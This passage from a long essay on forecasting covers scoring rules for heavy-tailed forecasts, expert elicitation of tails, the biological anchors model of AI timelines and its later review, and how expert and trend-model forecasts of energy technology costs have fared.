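| 10^20 FLOP/s | −16.0 | −2.0 | 4.9 | 0.8 |
| 10^25 FLOP/s | −56.0 | −3.8 | 9.9 | 4.1 |

A gains 2 points on the logarithmic score by being right and loses 14 by being wrong at 10^20, because a bell curve's logarithmic score falls with the square of the distance from its centre. The CRPS penalises thin tails much less, because it rises only in proportion to the distance. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* uses a yes-or-no question to show how harsh the logarithmic score is. Moving from 99% to 99.9% gains 0.009 if the forecast is right and loses an extra 2.3 if it is wrong.

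Metaculus softens that penalty by adding a flat layer of height 0.01 to every curve, on a scale where an even spread over the question's range has height 1. If question 2646 resolved at 10^20, A would score about 5 points below B instead of 14. Outside the range, Metaculus collects no curve and scores only the total probability beyond the limit. Two forecasters who each put 4.7% above 10^26 get the same score, even if one has 10^27 in mind and the other 10^40.

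The CRPS has its own weakness, which is that it cannot rank forecasts with infinite means against each other. *Convolution of Scale Invariant Continuous Ranked Probability Scores* (2023) notes that the CRPS is strictly proper for distributions with a finite mean, meaning that only the true distribution gets the best expected score. When the mean is infinite, the average distances in the formula are infinite too. In plain FLOP/s, the logistic, Laplace and Cauchy fits to the Metaculus crowd would all get infinitely bad scores, whatever the true value was.

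A finite mean doesn't guarantee sensible results either. In plain FLOP/s, B's CRPS is about 5×10^23 whether the true requirement is 10^15 or 10^20, because B's upper tail dominates the score. If the true requirement is 10^20, A's CRPS is about 10^20, so A beats B by a factor of thousands even though it gave a requirement that high a probability of only two in a hundred million. On the log scale, B scores much better than A.

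Taking logarithms doesn't make the far tail visible, however. Brehmer and Strokorb (2019), in *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties*, prove that no proper scoring rule can reliably separate forecasts by their tails, as long as the average scores are finite. Their proof starts with the true distribution G and another distribution F that has a heavier tail. A forecaster reports a blend, with a small share λ of F and the rest G. Compared with reporting the truth, the extra expected penalty is at most

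λ/(1 − λ) × D,

where D is how much worse it would be to forecast G than F if F were true. Shrinking λ brings the penalty as close to zero as anyone likes, but far enough out the blend always has F's heavy tail.

Suppose the normal curve fitted to the Metaculus crowd were exactly right, and a forecaster reported a blend of 99.9% that curve and 0.1% the Cauchy curve. The blend's density would never fall below 99.9% of the true density, so the blend would lower the expected logarithmic score by at most 0.001 per question. Yet it would overstate the probability of a requirement above 10^40 FLOP/s by a factor of about 200,000.

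Large errors closer to the centre can also get similar scores. Taillardat and colleagues consider a quantity whose true distribution has a heavy tail, and two forecasters who misjudge it in opposite directions. When the true chance of exceeding some value is one in 10,000, the first forecaster gives one in 100 and the second gives one in 100 million. Taillardat and colleagues describe the two as having nearly the same expected CRPS, around 0.7, but their formula gives 0.79 for the first and 0.68 for the second, compared with 0.58 for the true distribution. The forecaster who greatly underestimated the chance of extreme values therefore scores slightly better.

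Grading only the extreme cases makes things worse. After a disaster, people ask who predicted it, which favors forecasters who always predict disasters. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015) shows that restricting a proper score in this way makes it improper, so even the best possible forecast can lose. It is better to weight the CRPS towards a region chosen in advance and still score every case. *Weighted scoring rules and hypothesis testing* (2016) argues that such weighted scores are useful when only that region matters, because they can identify a forecast that is good there but poor elsewhere. But the theorem also applies to weighted scores, and Taillardat and colleagues found that the ranking of forecasters can change with the threshold, so a forecaster who chooses the threshold afterwards can pick one that favors their own forecast.

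Using several scores at once doesn't help, according to a proof by Allen, Koh and colleagues (2024) in *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts*. They propose checking separately how often outcomes exceed a high threshold and how far they exceed it. Both checks are necessary because a forecaster who gives every extreme value a tenth of its true probability will pass the second, since the tail has the right shape, even though extremes will happen ten times as often as forecast. Allen and colleagues tried their method on forecasts of rainfall in Europe.

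The newest proposal makes scoring usable in the tails by applying it only to the largest outcomes in a data set. *Scoring Rules with Normalized Upper Order Statistics for Tail Inference* (Bladt and Øhlenschlæger, 2026) divides each of these outcomes by a threshold, set by the next-largest outcome, and scores forecasts of the resulting ratios. As the data set grows, the threshold moves further out, and the distribution of the ratios depends only on how heavy the tail is. In simulations the method distinguished between tails of different heaviness, and Bladt and Øhlenschlæger used it to rank five models of injury claims from American car accidents.

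Insurers and weather services can check their tail probabilities against thousands of outcomes, but question 2646 will have only one, in 2075 or earlier. Even a hundred comparable questions would support only coarse judgments. About one of the hundred outcomes should land in a tail if its right probability is 0.7%, and about five if it is 4.7%. A hundred questions would therefore usually be enough to distinguish those two probabilities, but distinguishing 4.7% from 8.6% would take a few hundred.

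Brehmer and Strokorb point out, however, that users often need a high quantile, such as the value that the requirement has a 5% chance of exceeding, rather than the ultimate shape of the tail. Proper scores do exist for quantiles.

### The case for heavier tails

Many forecasters would say that the dangers of wide curves are a distraction, because the common mistake is to draw tails too thin. Experts' ranges exclude the true value too often, and their habits favour thin tails. *Better Decision Making in Drug Development Through Adoption of Formal Prior Elicitation* (2017) reports that experts often feel obliged to give a symmetric bell shape because they saw many normal distributions in their statistical training.

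The Metaculus crowd's forecast also supports heavier tails, at least on the high side. The crowd puts 4.7% probability above 10^26, almost seven times what a normal curve through its quartiles would give. The range may be too short, since AI Impacts lists published estimates up to 10^28.

Experiments on how people's guesses vary point the same way. *The impact of incorrect social information on collective wisdom in human groups* (2020) compared the spread of many people's estimates with several curves, including a normal, and found that a Laplace curve fitted best. An earlier study by the same group had found the much heavier-tailed Cauchy, but only because it lumped together questions with different spreads. These results describe differences between people, which need not match one person's uncertainty. They do suggest where heavy tails come from, though. Someone who is unsure how wide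 a bell curve should be is in effect mixing narrow curves with wide ones, and the mixture has heavier tails than a single bell curve.

The logarithmic score also penalizes a curve that is too narrow more than one that is too wide. If the truth follows a bell curve, a forecaster loses 0.81 points on average by stating half the correct SD and 0.32 by stating double. For a third and triple the correct SD, the losses are 2.9 and 0.65. A forecaster who can't tell which error is more likely should therefore lean towards the wider curve.

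But that argument depends on the score. The CRPS penalizes stating double the correct SD twice as much as stating half of it. Somebody who trains on the CRPS will therefore learn to draw narrower curves than somebody who is equally unsure about the width but trains on the logarithmic score. Which score is better depends on how much harm a surprise would do. For a funder who might waste a large investment, the logarithmic score's heavier penalty for surprises seems more appropriate.

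The evidence for heavy tails also applies only to the upper tail. The crowd's probability below 10^12 is half of what the Cauchy fit gives and lower than even the normal fit gives. A forecaster who switched to a Cauchy curve to avoid overconfidence about high requirements would double the probability that the requirement is very low and ordinary computers have long been fast enough. Making the upper tail too thin is probably the more common mistake for this quantity, but the correction should apply only to that tail unless the forecaster has a reason to doubt the lower one too.

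### Practical remedies

Working in logarithms prevents the worst failures. The median and other quantiles give the same forecasts on either scale, and the mean and the CRPS become usable. B's mean, for example, is an unremarkable 19.3 on the log10 scale. The one exception is a distribution with tails as heavy as the Cauchy's, which has no mean even in logarithms, so a report should lead with quantiles.

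The interviewer should also ask about the extremes directly. We learned more about the Metaculus crowd's upper tail from one question about 10^26 than from three quartiles. The drug-development specialists recommend showing experts both symmetric and lopsided examples before they start, and questioning them about the tails of their answers as well as the centre. For computing power, an interviewer might ask for the chance that 10^26 FLOP/s would not be enough, assuming that some amount is. Gosling also recommends feedback on the fitted curve, although this can't make the original judgments more precise.

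An analyst can also include uncertainty about the curve's shape in the answer. Oakley and O'Hagan (2007) object that the usual practice of fitting a single standard curve forces the expert's beliefs into that shape and ignores the many other shapes that would fit equally well. *Nonparametric elicitation for heavy-tailed prior distributions* (Gosling, O'Hagan and Oakley, 2007) instead treats the expert's true curve as an unknown to be estimated. The analyst starts by allowing a wide range of shapes, then uses the expert's answers to narrow it.

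A simpler version, which takes a few minutes, is to fit the same four curves to B's quartiles. The chance of needing more than 10^26 FLOP/s is then 1.3% with the normal, 2.6% with the logistic, 5.0% with the Laplace and 9.3% with the Cauchy. B could report a median of 10^19.3 FLOP/s, an even chance of lying between 10^17.3 and 10^21.3, and a chance of between 1% and 9% of exceeding 10^26. If a funder would make the same decision at 1% as at 9%, the tail needs no more work. Otherwise B has to estimate the chance of exceeding 10^26 directly, because the quartiles don't determine it.

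## Biological anchors: a weighted mixture of compute estimates and how it fared

Breaking a question into parts helped people estimate large numbers from almanacs, but that is weak evidence that it helps forecast technologies that do not exist yet. The best-documented attempt to forecast such a technology this way is the "biological anchors" model by Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker behind Carlsmith's report. In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), Cotra estimated when a developer could afford the computing power to train transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. The median estimate was about 2050. By early 2026 that looked about twenty years too late, although many of the model's assumptions had held up well.

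### Training compute and running speed

Carlsmith and forecasters A and B estimate a running speed, in FLOP/s, whereas Cotra needed the total amount of arithmetic in a training run, in FLOP. During training, a program works through examples and adjusts its parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour.

Running speed is still one of the inputs. Cotra takes 10^15 FLOP/s for the brain and assumes that a human-designed model needs ten times as much. That gives 10^16 FLOP per "subjective second", the time in which the model takes in as much as a person does in one second. For most of Cotra's hypotheses, the total is then

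training FLOP = F × H × N,

where F is the FLOP per subjective second, H is the length of one training example in subjective seconds, and N is the number of examples. Cotra calls H the effective horizon length. The research group Epoch AI describes it as roughly the amount of data that shows whether a small change to the model has made it better or worse. N grows as about the 0.8 power of the number of parameters.

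For instance, training on 3×10^13 examples, each 32 seconds long, would take about 10^31 FLOP. A computer running at 10^16 FLOP/s could run the finished model at human speed but would need about 30 million years to train it.

The disagreement between A and B matters more for training than for running. Cotra assumes the number of parameters rises in proportion to F, so multiplying F by ten multiplies the training requirement by 10^1.8, or about 63. Replacing A's median with B's, which is 4.8 orders of magnitude higher, would therefore raise the training requirement by 8.6 orders of magnitude.

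### Six anchors and their weights

Nobody knows which biological process is the right comparison for training an AI, so Cotra made a separate distribution under each of six hypotheses and gave each hypothesis a subjective weight.

| Hypothesis | Assumption about training | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Comparable to a brain's computation from birth to age 32 | 10^28 | 5% |
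| Short horizon | Neural network, examples of 1 to 1,000 seconds | 10^31 | 20% |
| Genome | As many parameters as the human genome has bytes, examples lasting years | 3×10^33 | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Neural network, examples of 17 minutes to 12 days | 3×10^34 | 30% |
| Long horizon | Neural network, examples of 12 days to 32 years | 10^38 | 15% |
| Evolution | Comparable to the computation in all animals' nervous systems since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |
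| None of these | Even more than evolution | – | 10% |

The lifetime figure starts from 10^15 FLOP/s for 10^9 seconds, or 10^24 FLOP. Cotra raised this to 10^27 because engineers' designs are usually less efficient than nature's. AlphaStar, a 2019 game-playing program, had already used about 10^23 FLOP, at a cost of around a million dollars. If that were enough for transformative AI, some company would probably have built it. Cotra therefore gave no probability to values below 10^23 and reduced the probability of values up to 10^27. These changes removed about 30% of the lifetime distribution and moved its median to 10^28.

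Cotra calculates the evolution figure by assuming that the typical ancestor had the nervous system of a nematode, which performs about 10^4 FLOP/s, and that 10^21 such animals were alive at any time. Over 10^16 seconds, they would have performed 10^41 FLOP.

To set the weights, Cotra first judged that there was a 90% chance that evolution's total compute or less would be enough, and an 80% chance that the long-horizon amount or less would be. Cotra gave the medium horizon the most weight because she thought developers could probably find shortcuts that replace months of experience with hours or days.

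The combined distribution is a linear pool with hypotheses in place of forecasters. The three hypotheses with the lowest compute estimates hold 35% of the weight, and the medium-horizon hypothesis brings the total to 65%, so the overall median is close to the medium-horizon median. If every hypothesis had a standard deviation of three orders of magnitude, an invented but plausible figure, the overall median would be about 10^35 FLOP. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* puts the full spread at more than 20 orders of magnitude.

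Cotra allowed for the possibility that all six hypotheses are wrong, but only by being too low. The probability assigned to "none of these" represents compute requirements above those of the evolution hypothesis, and the model assumes that in this case transformative AI will not arrive this century. Doubt about the whole list could therefore only make the forecast later.

### From compute to dates

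The second half of the model estimates when a developer could afford the required computation. According to Epoch AI's summary, Cotra expected the price of computation to halve every 2.5 years or so, until it had fallen by six orders of magnitude. Spending on the largest training run would double every two years after 2025, up to 1% of the GDP of the largest economy. Better algorithms would halve the computation needed for a given result every two to three years, up to a limit that depended on the hypothesis.

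Forecasters often combine these trends into "effective compute", which Epoch AI defines as actual training compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency. A developer that doubles both its training compute and the efficiency of its algorithms quadruples its effective compute.

The model gave about an 8% chance of transformative AI before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. The cumulative probability reached 10% in 2031 and 50% in 2052, and Cotra rounded the median to 2050. In 2022, Cotra moved the median to 2040.

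Cotra's model used an elaborate probability distribution for the training requirement but mostly single values for the yearly trends. She also spent much less time on the trends, and least of all on algorithmic progress.

### Yudkowsky's objection and Karnofsky's reply

The best-known criticism came from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the institute that funded The Uncertain Future. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Yudkowsky (2021) argued that brains and AI programs use computation so differently that knowing how much one needs is almost no help in estimating how much the other needs. He noted that the brain's power consumption, about 20 watts, would likewise have been no help in predicting when AI would arrive.

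Yudkowsky also expected new paradigms, meaning ways of building AI that a steady rate of algorithmic progress cannot represent. The blogger Scott Alexander reviewed the dispute (Alexander, *Biological Anchors*, 2022) and found these two objections the most persuasive. On their own, they mostly make the forecast more uncertain. But Yudkowsky also thought the date was too late, because if existing methods would take until the 2050s, researchers would look for better ones and probably find them before then.

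In the comments on Yudkowsky's essay, Jacob Cannell makes a related complaint that the mixture "ends up smearing probability mass over many anchors", most of them poorly grounded in engineering knowledge. Users can change the weights, but Cannell expects most readers to look only at the default median. Giving every hypothesis some weight is reasonable if at least one is roughly right, but it does not help if they all share a mistaken assumption, such as that biology is a useful guide.

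Holden Karnofsky, who helped lead Open Philanthropy, replied that the argument neither depends on modern deep learning being the method that succeeds nor ignores paradigm changes. Cotra had discussed the possibility that transformative AI would come by a different route. Epoch AI describes the model's date as a "soft upper bound" because training one enormous model is a brute-force method, and AI would arrive sooner if somebody found a more efficient one. For this reason, Cotra thought the model gave too little probability to AI in the long run, although it might give too much in the short run because of unforeseen obstacles such as regulation.

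That answers the objection about ignoring paradigm shifts well, but it makes the median harder to interpret. Cotra presented 2050 as her best guess. If it is an upper bound, her best guess should be earlier.

Another defence, from Carl Shulman in the same comments, is that computing power deserves the most attention because it has grown by many orders of magnitude, while the number of researchers has grown by only a few. Vanessa Kosoy doubts that better algorithms can always be converted into an equivalent amount of hardware. A chatbot built like ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s, might never match a modern language model, however much hardware it had. If the conversion fails in this way, there is no meaningful figure for the computation transformative AI would need with 2020 algorithms.

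In chess, for example, Paul Christiano reports that modern algorithms could have won the 1995 computer championship with about 50 times less computation than the winner used, while modern hardware would have cut the cost by a factor of far more than 1,000. But software looks far more important for reaching the 2015 standard, because the old programs barely improve with more hardware. The measured rate of algorithmic progress therefore depends on the level of performance, and this turned out to be the model's weak point.

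### Tournament forecasts as inputs

The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which had 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, included three questions that resembled inputs to Cotra's model. In *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, Hadshar put the superforecasters' median answers into the model and left the training requirement unchanged.

| Input | Cotra | XPT superforecasters |
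|---|---|---|
| FLOP per dollar | 3.8×10^18 in 2025 | 7×10^17 in 2024 |
| Price of computation halves every | 2.5 years | 4.1 years |
| Cost of the largest training run | $1 billion in 2025 | $35 million in 2024 |
| Spending on it doubles every | 2.5 years | 8.4 years |
| Algorithms halve the requirement every | 2 to 3.5 years | 1.6 years |

Multiplying the price and spending figures gives a largest run of about 4×10^27 FLOP for Cotra and 2.5×10^25 for the superforecasters, a gap of more than 100 times before any trends are applied. Part of the gap comes from how the tournament framed its questions. For example, it asked for retail chip prices, while Cotra allowed for large companies' discounts. The tournament's question on algorithms also covered only image classification. On spending, many superforecasters took current costs and added a modest multiplier, while Cotra worked backwards from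 what a company might pay for a transformative model.

| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's inputs | 8% | 46% | 78% | 2050 |
| XPT median inputs | 3% | 20% | 60% | about 2090 |
| XPT most aggressive inputs | 6% | 32% | 71% | about 2065 |
| XPT most conservative inputs | 1% | 7% | 31% | after 2100 |

The slower growth in spending was the largest cause of the later dates. The aggressive case combines the superforecasters' 5% quantile for hardware prices with their 95% quantiles for spending and algorithmic efficiency, and the conservative case does the reverse. The two cases are too far apart to be a 90% range, which is how Hadshar treats them. If the three errors were independent, the chance of all of them being that extreme in the aggressive direction would be one in 8,000. Even the aggressive case gave a median of 2065.

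Some of the inputs soon proved wrong. By 2023, Epoch AI's estimate of FLOP per dollar was outside the superforecasters' 90% range, and the most expensive training run had cost more than their median forecast for the end of 2024. Cotra's forecast of compute prices was also wrong, but closer. The billion-dollar training run Cotra forecast was still more than ten times the largest known cost.

In a survey after the tournament that asked the superforecasters directly, their median probability of transformative AI by 2070 was 3.75%, compared with about 35% from Cotra's model with their own inputs. They probably did not accept Cotra's training requirement, so the gap does not prove they were inconsistent. But the survey defined transformative AI as a year of more than 15% growth in the world economy, and they gave such a year only a 3% chance by 2100. An event can't be less likely by 2100 than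 by 2070, which suggests their direct answers were not very carefully worked out.

### The 2026 review

In February 2026, Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* compared the model with measured trends and newer forecasts, because transformative AI had not yet arrived. Most of these forecasts put human-level AI between the late 2020s and the 2040s.

Alexander concludes that most of the model held up. Progress had come largely from bigger training runs, and performance had risen fairly predictably with effective compute. Cotra was roughly right about spending and hardware prices. The new paradigm Yudkowsky predicted had not appeared, though he was right that the date would be earlier than the model estimated. Critics of the review reply that reasoning models, which use extra computation while answering, partly changed the paradigm. Alexander thinks that change was too small to explain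 the model's error.

The strange anchors affected the estimates less than critics expected. Alexander reports that dropping every hypothesis except a human-sized brain with a horizon of hours to days barely changes the estimates, because the highest and lowest hypotheses cancel out. This is true of the median, but the choice of horizon still matters, since Cotra's short-horizon and long-horizon medians are seven orders of magnitude apart, or about twenty years of progress at the model's rates.

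The worst error was in algorithmic progress. Cotra's figure was equivalent to an improvement of about 30% a year, while Epoch AI's later estimate was 200%, a threefold gain. Measured physical compute was growing 3.6-fold a year, so effective compute was growing about 10.7-fold a year in total. Multiplying Cotra's long-run trends gives only about 2.3-fold a year.

Cotra relied mainly on a study of image classifiers by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown. They found that the computation needed to match AlexNet, a program from 2012, halved about every 16 months. Cotra assumed slower progress for transformative AI, since researchers can optimize directly for a narrow benchmark but not for a goal that nobody has reached. Later research found that measured progress differs by a factor of ten between tasks, and is faster on hard tasks, where more improvements remain to be found, than on easy ones, which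 by then included matching AlexNet.

A simple calculation shows how much this one rate matters. The largest training runs in 2020 used about 10^23 FLOP, twelve orders of magnitude below the median requirement of about 10^35. If all the trends are constant, then

years needed = 12 / (h + s + a),

where h, s and a are the orders of magnitude gained each year from cheaper hardware, higher spending and better algorithms. Doubling every 2.5 years gives 0.12 each for h and s. An improvement of 30% a year gives 0.11 for a. The total is 0.35 orders of magnitude a year, so the gap closes in 34 years, in 2054. This ignores both the quick rise in spending that Cotra expected before 2025 and the later limits on growth, but these push in opposite directions, and the result is close to the full model's 2052.

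| Assumed algorithmic progress | Requirement halves every | Date |
|---|---|---|
| 30% a year (Cotra) | 2.6 years | 2054 |
| Image-classifier trend without Cotra's adjustment | 16 months | 2046 |
| Fastest trend that Cotra cited | 13 months | 2043 |
| 200% a year (Epoch AI's later estimate) | 7.6 months | 2037 |

Correcting both algorithms and physical compute gives 2032. Correcting only physical compute gives 2038, almost the same as correcting only algorithms, so algorithmic progress may explain slightly less of the error than people usually say. But the calculation exaggerates the error in physical compute, because it leaves out the jump to a billion-dollar training run that Cotra expected by 2025.

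Alexander points to a similar result from John Crox, who in 2025 updated Tom Davidson's extension of Cotra's model and got a date of around 2030. His update also included a new assumption about how much AI research existing systems could already automate. The faster growth rates alone moved the date only from about 2040 to 2034.

In *Open Thread 422*, Alexander reports another flaw that David Schneider-Joseph noticed in the model's starting point. Cotra estimated that human designs are about 2.5 orders of magnitude worse than the brain, based partly on comparisons such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. Those comparisons would have given much the same answer in 2000 or 2040, but the model uses the result as an estimate for algorithms in 2020 specifically. The date matters because even at Cotra's slow rate, algorithms improve about 190-fold in twenty years.

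### One bad input or social pressure

Alexander's explanation is that one bad estimate can ruin a forecast that gets nearly everything else right. A rival explanation is that social pressure influenced the result. On this view, a more accurate figure for algorithmic progress would have produced a date that seemed absurdly early in 2020, and Cotra would have adjusted something else until the answer looked reasonable. This would not have required anyone to be dishonest. Social pressure can also act through an institution's choice of an author whose sincere conclusions will not shock it.

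Supporters of this explanation point out that Cotra's 2022 revision moved in the same direction as opinion in the field, and that Cotra attributed it more to further thought and discussion than to new events. The revision also changed several other inputs, so the 2020 report could have reached an earlier date in other ways. But the revision came before the release of ChatGPT, when opinion shifted most. In the forum discussion *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, a participant with some inside knowledge of Open Philanthropy recalls that its other reports on AI timelines disagreed with Cotra's, one with a much later median and another with a much earlier one. That would be odd if the organisation had wanted a particular answer.

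By the calculation above, pressure on this one input could explain at most about half of the error in the date. Cotra had discretion over the adjustment to the image-classifier trend, and leaving it out would have moved the date from 2054 to 2046, rather than to 2037. The rest of the error came from a lack of evidence. Cotra knew of only one other systematic study, and its range of halving times, 13 to 36 months, also excluded the later estimate. Pressure could still have affected the weights or the training requirement, but nobody can test that from the published numbers.

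### How wide the input should have been

The AI researcher Marius Hobbhahn criticised the model for treating algorithmic efficiency and the price of computation as fixed values instead of distributions. Alexander agrees that distributions might have shown how important these inputs were.

The distribution would have had to be very wide. Cotra's 30% a year corresponds to a halving time of 2.6 years, and the later estimate of 200% a year corresponds to 7.6 months, a 4.2-fold difference. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three estimates of between 6 and 8 months, so the later figure does not depend on one source. A log-normal centred on Cotra's value would need an SD of 0.38 orders of magnitude to have its 5% quantile at 7.6 months. Its central 90% range would then run from 7.6 months to 11 years.

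Few forecasters would have given a range that wide. The superforecasters' 90% range for image classification, made two years later, was about 1.5 to 3.4 years. Doubling their SD, the usual size of correction for expert overconfidence, would still have left 7.6 months outside the range. A distribution with extra width only on the fast side would have covered the later estimate without allowing for an 11-year halving time. But Cotra's reasons for adjusting the trend were all reasons to expect slower progress, so any extra width would probably have gone on the slow side.

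A wide distribution over the halving time would also have changed the median forecast little. Suppose Cotra had given a 20% chance to a halving time of 7.6 months, 60% to 2.6 years and 20% to 11 years. With the simple growth model and an SD of three orders of magnitude for each hypothesis, the chance of affordable transformative AI by 2035 rises from 7% to 13%, and the median moves from 2054 to about 2052. The wider distribution would have given readers more warning of an early date, but moving the median to the 2030s required a better estimate of the halving time.

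## How elicited forecasts of technology quantities have turned out

Cotra's forecast is a single case, so it can't show how accurate experts' distributions usually are. Energy technologies provide more evidence. Between 2007 and 2016, researchers asked many groups of experts for probability distributions over future energy costs, and some of those costs are now known. Several of the technologies also have long price histories, so analysts can check whether the experts outperformed a simple trend model.

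### Experts and trend models on energy costs

Meng, Way and colleagues (2021) made the first systematic comparison of expert and model-based forecasts of technology costs, in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*. They took experts' earlier forecasts for six technologies and made their own with four trend models, starting from various past years. They compared both with actual costs in 2019, at most ten years later. The technologies are listed in CORDIS's *How reliable are forecasts of future energy technology costs?*, a European Commission research summary, as nuclear power, solar panels, onshore wind, offshore wind and two kinds of electrolysis cell, which use electricity to make hydrogen.

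Some of the models used Moore's law in its general sense, which is that a technology's cost falls by a steady percentage each year. The others used Wright's law, under which the cost falls by a steady percentage each time cumulative production doubles.

The models' 5–95% ranges contained the 2019 cost much more often than the experts' ranges did, although some models did better than others. The models' medians were also closer to the actual cost for five of the six technologies. Meng and colleagues also compared forecasts for 2030, which can't be checked yet, and the experts' ranges were again generally narrower than the models'. The experts therefore seem to have been overconfident about technology costs, as experts are on most other subjects.

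Both methods underestimated progress. For five of the six technologies, the median forecasts were higher than the actual cost. Meng and colleagues think the likely cause is structural change across the energy sector, driven by policy and by social and market forces, which a trend fitted to earlier data can't predict. With only six technologies, however, at least five medians would be too high about one time in nine even if each was equally likely to be too high or too low and the errors were independent. And the errors were probably not independent, since the same climate policies affected several of the technologies.

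Members of the team made similar points in *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, an account from CMCC, an Italian climate research centre. They note that some of the experts' ranges included the actual cost, and they do not conclude that models are better in most cases.

The way researchers questioned the experts may explain part of the poor record. Nemet, Diaz Anadon and Verdolini, in *Quantifying the Effects of Expert Selection*, found that experts interviewed in person gave wider ranges and more optimistic best-case estimates than those surveyed online or by mail. Both differences would have made the ranges more likely to include costs that fell unexpectedly fast. Academics and public officials also gave wider ranges than experts from private companies.

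*Clean technology cost projections* cites recent studies in which many cost forecasts were too high, especially for solar panels and batteries. But forecasts of the cost of American nuclear power were too low by a factor of about three for several decades, according to *How predictable is technological progress?* (2015). Lowering every cost forecast in response to the solar record would have made the nuclear forecasts worse.

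### How a trend model sets its range

A trend model calculates its range from the technology's own history, so nobody has to judge how uncertain to be. In the simplest version, the natural logarithm of the cost changes each year by a fixed average amount plus a random shock. If the shocks have an SD of K and the analyst has seen m yearly changes, a forecast τ years ahead has an error variance of

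K² × (τ + τ²/m).

The first term is the total effect of future shocks. The second comes from misjudging the average yearly change, an error that grows with every year of the forecast. A short history therefore widens the range, particularly for distant dates.

*How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) gives the necessary figures for many products. The next table applies the formula to two of them, milk and phthalic anhydride (an industrial chemical).

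| | Milk | Phthalic anhydride |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly cost figures available | 78 | 18 |
| Average yearly change in log cost | −0.020 | −0.076 |
| SD of the yearly changes | 0.023 | 0.152 |
| Median forecast after ten years | 82% of today's cost | 47% of today's cost |
| 90% range after ten years | 72% to 93% | 17% to 127% |

The chemical's cost has fallen much faster, but so erratically that the model's range includes an increase. An expert who knew only that the cost had been falling by about 7% a year might well have given a narrower range.

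The formula assumes that one year's shock has no bearing on the next. *How predictable is technological progress?* uses a version in which successive changes are correlated, which makes long-range errors larger, and finds that it fits the actual errors well if the correlation is strong enough. The paper tests the method by hindcasting, which means forecasting from the data available at some past date and comparing the forecast with what happened. Its abstract reports that, after rescaling, errors for 53 technologies and many forecast lengths all followed a single distribution. Pooling the technologies matters because most of the cost histories have only 15 or 20 points, too few to test the model's ranges individually. Experts' forecasts are much harder to check this way, because an analyst can't now elicit the forecast an expert would have made in 1985.

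Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, compared six proposed laws by hindcasting on 62 technologies, and Wright's law gave the best forecasts. Their statistical model assumes that costs return to a fixed trend line after each shock. *How predictable is technological progress?* argues that it is better to treat shocks as permanent.

The choice between Moore's and Wright's laws often matters little. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* finds that their errors are highly correlated. In its milk data, the two laws agree because cumulative production grows by a nearly constant 0.7% a year, so a cost that falls steadily with production also falls steadily with time. Both laws forecast a decline of about 2% a year.

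The two laws give different forecasts when production speeds up or slows down, and Wright's law then also requires a forecast of production. For example, *From Sputnik to Starship* uses Wright's law to project that the cost of launching a kilogram into orbit will fall from about $3,800 to $300 by 2040, assuming the payload sent to orbit keeps growing by 13.3% a year. The study also considers slower and faster growth, but someone still has to judge which case is most likely.

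### Two surveys of wind experts

Forecasts of wind power costs show how a large panel can go wrong. In *Expert elicitation survey on future wind energy costs*, Wiser, Jenni and colleagues (2016) asked 163 of the world's leading wind experts to estimate the levelized cost of wind power, which is the lifetime cost of a wind farm divided by the electricity it generates. The experts gave a median scenario and a low-cost scenario, with a 10% chance that costs would be lower than in the low-cost scenario.

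Berkeley Lab's *Are We Underestimating the Potential for Wind Energy Cost Reductions* (2021) reports that by 2019 and 2020, the actual costs of both onshore and offshore wind were below even the low-cost scenario. With a calibrated panel, this should happen one time in ten, so the result does not prove overconfidence, but it shows that a large panel does not protect against a shared mistake. If the experts' errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging 163 of them leaves an error 71% as large as one expert's, and adding a thousand more experts would barely reduce it.

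The cost of onshore wind would also have been hard to forecast with a trend model, because in the five years before the second survey it fell by 35–46% for every doubling of capacity, two to four times the long-term rate. Berkeley Lab says that nearly all forecasts from around 2015 were wrong.

The 140 experts in the second survey, in 2020, expected costs to fall from 2019 levels by 17–35% by 2035 and by 37–49% by 2050, depending on the type of wind farm. The costs they forecast were about half what the 2015 panel had predicted for the same years. In their low-cost scenario, costs fell by 54–64% by 2050, while in their high-cost scenario, costs could rise in the near term.

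The experts may have overcorrected. In *Dynamic models for clean energy technology diffusion and improvement*, Baumgärtner (2025) forecasts solar and wind costs by splitting them into components. He concludes that solar costs will probably keep falling, but wind may soon reach its lowest possible cost. A panel that revises its forecasts by a factor of two after five years of news should have had wide ranges for 2050 in the first place.

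### Asking experts for something other than the cost

Berkeley Lab can only speculate about why the 2015 panel was wrong, but several of the causes it suggests, including competitive auctions, low interest rates and cheap materials, have little to do with turbine engineering. In *A strategy to improve expert technology forecasts*, Savage, Davis and colleagues (2021) proposed combining the judgments of technical experts with those of specialists in policy and technology adoption. In their pilot study, forecasters who had read briefings on these broader factors gave wider ranges than those who had not. Wider ranges would probably have helped the wind panel, but the pilot does not show that the briefings made forecasts more accurate.

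A more radical change is to stop asking experts for costs. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* (Mueller, Steffen and Schmidt, 2026) describes a method that Sievert and colleagues published in 2024 for technologies too new to have a price history. Experts rate how complex the technology's design is and how much engineers have to customize it for each site. The analyst then looks up how fast costs fell for past technologies with similar ratings and uses the distribution of those rates in Wright's law.

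The key quantity is the experience rate, the percentage by which cost falls with each doubling of cumulative capacity. If the cost starts at C₀ and the experience rate is E, the cost after n doublings is

C₀ × (1 − E)ⁿ.

Small differences in the rate therefore lead to large differences in cost. Ten doublings at 5% leave the cost at 60% of its starting value, while ten at 20% leave it at 11%. Solar power's rate, which one study puts at 34%, would reduce it to under 2%. Rates can also be negative, and at −20% the cost would rise to about six times its starting value.

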